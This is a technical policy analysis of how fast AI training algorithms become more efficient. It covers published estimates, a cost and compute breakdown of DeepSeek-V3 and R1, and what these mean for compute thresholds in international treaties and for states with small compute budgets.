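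Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7-fold, and all other innovations together for 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues is only about 6.5 times as large.

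The extrapolation spans roughly five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total could be from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Under a less favourable way of varying the difference, it could be from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold. Even the wider range corresponds to only 1.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year, and the two changes account for most of the gain in every case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the evidence against a single multiplier for efficiency as conclusive. That seems too strong for experiments this small, although the direction of the effect is plausible.

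If gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. The developer's efficiency grows 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with size, but it stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The developer could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years without finding anything new, but only while its budget kept growing.

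### What one global rate does to small budgets

A treaty that multiplied every state's compute by the same yearly factor to account for better algorithms would overstate the progress of states with small budgets, if those states trained their models from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law predicts. But an H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, and the states that concern treaty designers use far more compute to train their main models.

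The distortion is smaller for more realistic gaps. State X has 16 times the compute of state Y, so an innovation that behaved like the Transformer would cut X's compute needs by a factor about 2.2 times as large as Y's. If X had 100 times the compute, the factor would be about 3.6 times as large. These differences arise once and do not compound each year. They are also smaller than the uncertainty in the yearly rates, since assuming 16-fold instead of 3-fold changes the estimate more than 5-fold after one year.

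States with small budgets may also find it harder to discover which methods work at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some improvements help little, or even do harm, until a developer uses enough compute, so a state that can afford only small experiments might reject them. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large budgets because their budgets were growing. A state that could not expand its compute would have more reason to look for methods that work well at its own scale, and predictions based on past data would then underestimate its prospects.

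The finding that small training budgets gain less from better algorithms seems to conflict with evidence that they catch up within months. The results differ because Gundlach and colleagues compare models trained from scratch on the same text, whereas Scher's data include models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. A single national value of A would have to cover both cases, even though a state may lose access to foreign models without losing any of its own skill.

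### Better data and post-training

Some of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 appeared nearly six years after GPT-2, and if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that algorithms alone explain such a gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of it came from better training data, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter them heavily, add expert-written examples and generate synthetic text with other models. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, put the gain from better data at no more than 3-fold and regard even that as highly uncertain. They cite a dataset study with a claimed 10-fold gain from its own collection, although most older web collections were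 within 3-fold of one another.

Most estimates also miss much of what developers gain from post-training, where reinforcement learning has become important. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training. Scher and the December 2025 study capture its effect on scores, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, though not for Grok 4. Ho thinks nobody can yet estimate a reliable trend from public information because developers publish so little about this phase.

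The existing figures either describe single improvements or are based on judgement. One 2025 analysis found that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics questions as if their developers had used about ten times as much pre-training compute. That was a single jump, and the models cost more to run. An earlier study estimated the gain from most individual post-training techniques at 5-fold to 30-fold, but gains from several techniques may overlap, as they did in the ablations. Anthropic has used a rate of 3-fold a year, which it called an informal estimate and did not explain.

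Ho's best guess in 2026 is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all of training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that his estimate might change from one day to the next. It is an informed judgement, as no one has yet measured the rate for post-training directly. Some evidence suggests that scale matters here too, since better reinforcement learning algorithms have been found to change how steeply results improve with compute.

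### Why token prices are a different quantity

The prices developers charge per token have fallen very quickly. Scher calculated that the price per token for a model with a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median threshold and 82-fold a year by his weighted average. Epoch AI found yearly rates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three levels of capability. These figures don't measure progress in A, which describes the compute needed to train a model, because token prices are what developers charge to run one.

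A company can cut its prices by accepting a smaller profit, buying cheaper chips or keeping its chips busier, without making training any cheaper. The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of an answer. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison costs about as much per token as the older one, but its answers cost more because they use many more tokens. The same innovation can thus make a model cheaper to train and more expensive to run.

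Other researchers have corrected for some of this. One analysis that Scher cites counted the tokens models actually use and found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For models that anyone can download, where competition keeps profits low, the decline was 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware (90% interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines this number with estimates for pre-training because they are so close. The agreement is some evidence that both areas have progressed at similar speeds. But a treaty could not use the prices a state's companies charge to calculate the state's training efficiency, because those companies may be running models that someone else trained.

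### Choosing a rate

For a treaty concerned with how soon a state can reproduce a known capability, a rate of 10-fold to 20-fold a year has the best support. The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one threshold, and the 3-fold figure leaves out post-training and most of what followers learn from existing models. For a state that must rely on its own models and published methods, 2-fold to 7-fold a year is more plausible. The table's yearly factors for Mertens and colleagues and its range for Gundlach and colleagues are converted from their published totals.

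| Source | Models from | What the estimate covers | Method | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, text prediction | Scaling law with a yearly trend | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval); 1.5 to 64 on updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, text prediction | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 1.3 to 3.8 (varying the exponents) |
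| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Gains shared by all developers | Regression on test scores | 2.7-fold | 3.3 on hard mathematics |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training, frontier models | Capability index against compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Catch-up progress | Later models that match earlier ones | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
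| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catch-up progress | Cheapest model at each score | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200 (80% interval around an overall guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI | Review in 2026 | All training, including post-training | Expert judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

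## How DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cut training compute

A yearly rate averages over many models and doesn't show how developers saved compute. DeepSeek is one of the few leading developers that have published their methods in detail. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a month before R1.

The chip time that a training run needs depends on three quantities:

chip time = operations / (peak speed × utilisation)

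A developer can save chip time by using fewer operations, running each chip faster, or raising utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Only using fewer operations lowers training compute, the quantity most thresholds are based on. DeepSeek did all three, and it also got a better model from the same number of operations.

### Where V3's savings came from

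The largest saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of these parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the number of operations depends on the smaller figure. The true saving is less than 18-fold, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably perform better than V3.

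*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, traces the idea to Google's translation model GShard in 2020 and the language model Mixtral in January 2024. DeepSeek divided the work more finely than earlier models did and found a better way to share it among the experts. The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other chips stand idle. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which it lowers after a training step if the expert had too much work and raises if it had too little. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5%, although the score on a general knowledge test fell by about a point.

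Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model is running. As a model writes an answer, it stores lists of numbers for every earlier token so that it does not have to calculate them again. With V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer, but expanding them when they are needed takes extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, V3 uses as much arithmetic on attention as on the rest of its parameters, whereas Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches that point at about 50,000. The technique makes V3 cheaper to serve, but it would look like a loss of efficiency if efficiency were measured by counting operations.

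DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, where developers had usually used 16-bit. This leaves the number of operations unchanged but in theory doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. Because 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, one unusually large number can make all the numbers scaled with it less accurate, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups. It also found that the Nvidia H800 chips it used kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, it moved the running totals to 32-bit registers after every 128 elements. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. This matters for a treaty because two states with equal stocks in H100-equivalents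 could differ almost twofold in training speed if only one had mastered 8-bit training.

Multi-token prediction gets more out of each passage of training text. An ordinary model learns to predict the next token, and V3 also learned to predict the one after that, using a small extra module that DeepSeek can remove after training. When DeepSeek added the module to a model with 229 billion parameters, the score on a programming test rose from 44.5% to 53.7%. Gains on other tests were smaller, and the general knowledge score again fell by about a point. The model's loss on a standard collection of text hardly changed, so methods that infer algorithmic efficiency from text prediction, such as the one Ho and colleagues used, would have shown almost no improvement.

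The remaining savings came from scheduling. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between neighbouring chips than the H100 has. Epoch AI estimates their speed at around 100 gigabytes per second for a common type of exchange, compared with 225 for the H100. A mixture of experts needs fast links more than a dense model does, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculates that sending the tokens to the experts over the network between servers could have taken 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, communication could have taken longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

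DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets the chips calculate on one batch while the data for another is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to handle communication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by the company, describes the whole model as designed around the limits of its hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction but drops the four-server limit.

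### What the training run took

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took about 3.7 days, or 180,000 chip-hours, so pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. A further phase that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the widely repeated claim that DeepSeek had built a leading model for $6 million.

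The formula C ≈ 6ND turns parameters (N) and training tokens (D) into operations. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters, a convention that Epoch AI and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, both follow:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

An inspector who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is six times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, while the correct figure is a third of the threshold. A treaty that relies on this formula would therefore have to specify which parameters count.

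The natural comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later additions, reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 30.84 million chip-hours.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 11 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.0 |
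| Training compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11 |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 |

The last row, which follows from the two above it, is surprising. Even with its work on 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling, DeepSeek got only about as many useful operations out of each chip as Meta, which had chips with faster links and a simpler model. That work offset the difficulties that the mixture of experts and the H800 had created, and nearly all of the elevenfold saving came from needing fewer operations.

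V3 beat Llama on some tests and lost on others. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the two models before post-training, V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro against Llama's 52.8%, and 61.6% against 49.0% on competition mathematics. Llama was slightly better at predicting text and clearly better at reading comprehension. DeepSeek had raised the proportion of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains some of V3's lead on those subjects. At text prediction, V3 did almost as well as Llama with an eleventh of the compute.

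Many people doubted DeepSeek's reported training figures when R1 made the company famous. Epoch AI found the claim of under-reporting implausible and thought the reported chip time was, if anything, high for a model of this design. It calculated that V3's chips achieved only about 23% of their peak speed. Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as V3 and performs much worse, which Epoch AI attributes to algorithmic progress rather than concealment. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so anyone can confirm the model's size (N). But a treaty inspector with only the finished model would have to trust the company's count of training tokens (D).

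### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, and described the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, made from V3's pre-trained version with no examples of human reasoning. At each step the model received 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. Software checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format, and gave it a reward r. The method, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimisation, then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

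advantage of an answer = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the correct answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Older methods use a second model, typically as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is relative to expectations. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

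Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work without being shown how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on a few thousand examples written in a clearer, conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning again with an additional reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated most of a set of about 800,000 training examples, in which DeepSeek included only correct solutions to the reasoning problems. DeepSeek trained the base model on this set and finished with another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, the last 400 of which also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

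The January 2025 paper gave no cost for any of this, but the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published later that year did. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. With another 5,000 chip-hours for producing the examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this is in addition to the roughly $6 million for V3.

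Epoch AI had already estimated that the reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. Its largest stated uncertainty was how many answers the model wrote. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, which is 128 times as many answers per step as the paper later reported. Yet R1-Zero used about a fifth of the chip time that the estimate implied, which suggests that the chips ran far below their peak speed in this phase. Even at peak speed, the reported hours would allow at most 8 × 10²³ operations. R1's total, including V3, is therefore between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ is still reasonable, though probably a little high. If reinforcement learning uses chips this inefficiently, a count of operations will understate how much hardware a developer has committed to it.

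R1 performed close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. It scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions against o1's 75.7%. It was far behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, at 30.1% against 47.0%. Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 tests with results for both models. DeepSeek ran the R1 tests and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and Epoch AI expects that developers' choice of tests will tend to favor their own models.

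Nobody can say how much less training compute R1 took than o1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much o1 used. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used R1 as a starting point for guessing at the scale of o1's reinforcement learning, because the two models score about the same. Because that estimate assumes the two models were similar, it can't show that R1 was more efficient. R1's public price per token was about 30 times lower than o1's, but Epoch AI thinks most of that difference came from OpenAI's higher profit margins.

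### What the figures leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.576 million covers only the official training run, not the earlier research or the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek reports that it completed this run without having to restart from an earlier point. The figure also excludes any failed attempts before the run, salaries, overheads, and the cost of DeepSeek-V2.5 and an early internal version of R1, whose answers were part of V3's post-training data. The $294,000 for R1 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

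The industry analysts SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put their cost at around $1 billion but cautioned that nobody outside the company could be certain of the report. If it is right, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 were about 4% of DeepSeek's total.

The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The estimates differ mostly in what they include, which could be the final training run, a year of research or the company's entire stock of chips. Only the final run has a published cost calculation.

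Figures for American companies' headline models leave out the same things, so the $6 million should be compared only with the cost of another final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges imply 86 million chip-hours, about 31 times V3's total. However, GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and R1 beat it on reasoning tests only because DeepSeek had added a kind of training that OpenAI had applied to o1 but not to GPT-4.5.

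### Whether V3 broke the trend

Amodei made the best-known case that V3 was nothing out of the ordinary in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had reasons to play the model down, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend US restrictions on chip sales to China. But he gave numbers, so his argument can be checked.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term "compute multipliers" for improvements that let a developer reach the same result with less compute. By his account, every leading company regularly finds small ones worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes finds one worth 2-fold, and very occasionally finds one worth 10-fold. He guessed that together they were cutting the cost of a given level of capability about 4-fold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's", and he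 thought a model of the same quality should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 in compute. On these estimates, a V3 that cost about an eighth as much as the American models would have been on trend. Taking DeepSeek's cost at face value, he thought the company was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

Assuming a full year's 4-fold saving is slightly generous. If Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, the two runs were 7 to 10 months apart, as Amodei wrote elsewhere in the essay. At 4-fold a year, that gap would produce a saving of 2.2-fold to 3.2-fold. With the allowance for quality, the expected total is 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold instead of 8-fold.

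The actual saving is also uncertain. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much to train as V3. The table shows the saving that different rates of progress would predict over 7 to 10 months, first if V3 was 2-fold worse, as Amodei judged, and then if the two models were equally good.

| Rate of progress | Source of the rate | Expected saving if V3 is 2-fold worse | Expected saving if V3 is as good |
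|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold a year | Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 3.6 to 4.6 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 4-fold a year | Amodei's guess | 4.5 to 6.3 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| 10-fold a year | Ho's 2026 guess for all training | 7.7 to 14 | 3.8 to 6.8 |
| 16-fold a year | Scher's median for catch-up progress | 10 to 20 | 5.0 to 10 |

After allowing for quality, a saving of 3.6-fold to 9-fold matches or falls below the trend at every rate except the lowest. V3 beats the trend mainly if it was as good as Sonnet and progress was slow. The rates are not quite comparable, because Amodei's includes cheaper hardware while the others cover only algorithms. But the catch-up rates are the more appropriate comparison, because DeepSeek was reaching a level that American companies had already reached, and V3 looks unremarkable against them.

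The weakest number in the calculation is the factor of 2, which Amodei did not derive. Results from DeepSeek's own tests were mixed. The October 2024 version of Sonnet fixed 50.8% of a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for V3, and also scored higher on graduate-level science. V3 scored much higher in mathematics and competitive programming. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics could reasonably drop the factor of 2, and would then find V3 on or somewhat ahead of Amodei's trend.

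Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would be 11 times V3's total. But Epoch labels the figure as imprecise, having inferred it from Sonnet's benchmark scores and cited Amodei's remark about the cost in support. The estimate assumes that Sonnet was about as efficient as other models of its time, so comparing operations instead of dollars still can't show whether V3 was more efficient than Sonnet.

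A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute can be calculated from published details, seems to show a sudden jump in efficiency. V3 came only five months later and needed an eleventh of the compute, when even a 10-fold improvement per year would predict a 2.6-fold saving. Much of that gap reflects how Meta built its models. Meta chose a dense design when mixtures of experts were already available, and Mertens and colleagues found its large models less efficient than DeepSeek's. Anyone who took Llama's cost as normal for a leading model would have seen costs collapse in December 2024, but companies that kept their own costs secret had less reason to be surprised.

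Epoch AI, which does not sell AI models, reached a conclusion similar to Amodei's. Its best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. Amodei acknowledged that V3 contained real innovations, and thought the difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

Amodei was less interested in R1, which he thought essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He argued that reinforcement learning was at an early stage, when spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pre-trained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to stop being true quickly as spending rose. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether he was underplaying R1-Zero,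 which the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test had rated as more important than R1. OpenAI may well have known privately that reinforcement learning works without human examples, but DeepSeek published this finding and most of the method. For other states short of compute, the publication may have mattered more than whether the method was new.

### What a treaty's records would have shown in January 2025

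If a treaty had ranked states by their largest training run, and V3 was China's largest, China would have been listed at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest American run with published details, Llama 3.1 405B, used 11 times as much, and Grok 3 would soon have increased the ratio. During the same weeks, Amodei described V3 as close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older.

V3 may not have been China's largest training run. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model with nearly twice V3's active parameters, so it would have taken more compute than V3 if Alibaba trained it on more than about 7.6 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek and Meta used. V3 scores higher on most tests. In that case, a measure based on the largest run could have assessed China by its less capable model, and V3's release would not have changed China's entry.

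R1 would have been even harder to notice. It scored 79.8% on AIME, up from V3's 39.2%, with about 5% more chip time, so a record of the largest run would have shown almost nothing new in the month when China's best model improved the most. A treaty could require post-training to be reported separately, but R1's took only 147,000 chip-hours, and any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

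A measure based on chip stock would have missed the event for a different reason. V3's 2,048 chips were less than 2% of the Chinese total that Pilz and colleagues counted, and the American lead in chips would have been the same if DeepSeek had never trained anything. Chip stock gives a better idea of what could come next. If Chinese developers had used all 110,000 H100-equivalents in that total the way DeepSeek used its own chips, they could have trained more than fifty models of V3's size at once.

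Neither measure would have shown what other states gained. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and by the time the *Nature* paper appeared, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 training examples to turn existing small models from Alibaba and Meta into reasoning models. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each model on them two or three times. For the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, 6ND gives at most 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, about one six-hundredth of V3's. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved in training V3, that is roughly 4,500 chip-hours, or $9,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

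## Where a state short of compute gets its efficiency

DeepSeek invented some of the methods behind V3 and took others from published papers. It also used R1's answers to improve smaller models that other companies had already trained. Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the same three sources of efficiency. A company short of compute can do its own research, copy other developers' innovations, or train on the outputs of stronger models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An efficiency gain narrows a gap like that only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one.

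### What it costs to invent a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated how much compute researchers use to develop a new method. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those inherited from earlier models. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the operations for every model its researchers had trained and to record the speed of their hardware. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 running at peak speed could repeat all their experiments in about 11 hours.

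Some innovations need a lot of hardware but very few operations. ZeRO is a way of spreading a model's training over many chips. Its inventors could test it without training whole models, but they needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible under a cap on operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap on hardware of eight H100s. He infers that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

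The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Both grew faster than chips became cheaper, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of what V3 took, and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. China has enough chips for many such projects, since Pilz and colleagues counted 110,000 H100-equivalents there in 2025. A state with only a few thousand chips could run very few. If research compute in two states grew 2.53-fold a year, and one state had a sixteenth as much as the other, it could run an experiment of a given size about three years later than the other.

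These figures probably understate what research takes. Barnett counted only the experiments in papers that introduced successful methods, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests at larger scale. According to Ho, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. The list also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers could probably have used less compute if they had needed to. A state may be able to demonstrate a good idea with eight H100s, but it needs far more to find out which of its ideas work.

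### Which methods work on a small budget

A state with little compute also needs methods that help at the scale it can afford. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish advances that save a similar proportion of compute at every scale, which they call compute-independent, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until a developer uses a lot of compute. They measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

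gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same performance

From published results, they estimated that the Transformer gave a 20-fold to 50-fold gain and mixtures of experts a 7-fold to 11-fold gain. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied each gave a gain of less than 2-fold. The 11-fold figure for mixtures of experts is the ratio between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in many other ways.

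The researchers then trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and varied the methods. They counted how many training steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the unmodified model.

| Method | What it does | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
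| Sparse attention | Lets each token consult only some of the earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores fewer numbers per token when the model runs | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Does the same arithmetic with less traffic to slow memory | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside each layer | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
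| Rotary position embeddings | Encode the order of tokens by rotating vectors | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention does not reduce the number of operations, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

The results only partly support the classification. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, as expected, but neither beat the unmodified model at either size. On this evidence, the claim that they help at large scale is an extrapolation. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may be more useful on small budgets. Two sizes so close together can't settle this, and the researchers stopped each run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full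 training. All these methods are public, so a state with a large budget can use them too.

### Whether scarcity forces efficiency

A state short of compute might be expected to do better research mainly because it needs efficiency more. Ho accepts that a shortage encourages companies to try risky ideas that could save a great deal of compute, whereas a company with an enormous training run loses more if an untested method fails. Barnett expects that researchers under tight caps would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and turn to methods that suit small budgets. DeepSeek fits this description in some respects. It developed multi-head latent attention and group relative policy optimisation itself, and its scheduling work on V3 would have been less useful to a company whose chips had faster links.

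A shortage of compute may change what researchers look for without increasing how much they find. Ho points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, two of the companies with the most compute. He concedes that they may not have needed so much compute to invent them, and Barnett's figure for the Transformer supports this, because a university could have paid for the experiments. But researchers with little compute had the same chance to make such an invention and so far have not made one of comparable size.

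Companies with more compute can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. He guesses that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. He also thinks leading companies may soon widen their advantage by running more copies of the best models as research assistants.

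Ho concludes that companies short of compute probably don't find new methods much faster than the leaders, and that the opposite is more likely. A list of famous inventions is weak evidence about the rate of invention, but the broader data also show no sign that scarcity speeds it up much. In estimates by Mertens and colleagues, which exclude reasoning models, DeepSeek used compute less efficiently than any of the other nine major developers.

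### Copying helps both sides

Copying takes less compute than inventing because the copier can skip many of the failed experiments. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute by Ho's estimate. Several companies similarly released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

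Unpublished methods spread as well. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explains that an important insight about training may fit in a sentence or two, and that researchers carry such insights with them when they change employers. She also lists thefts, including one in 2023 in which an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In another case, an American court convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google while he worked there, much of it about its AI chips.

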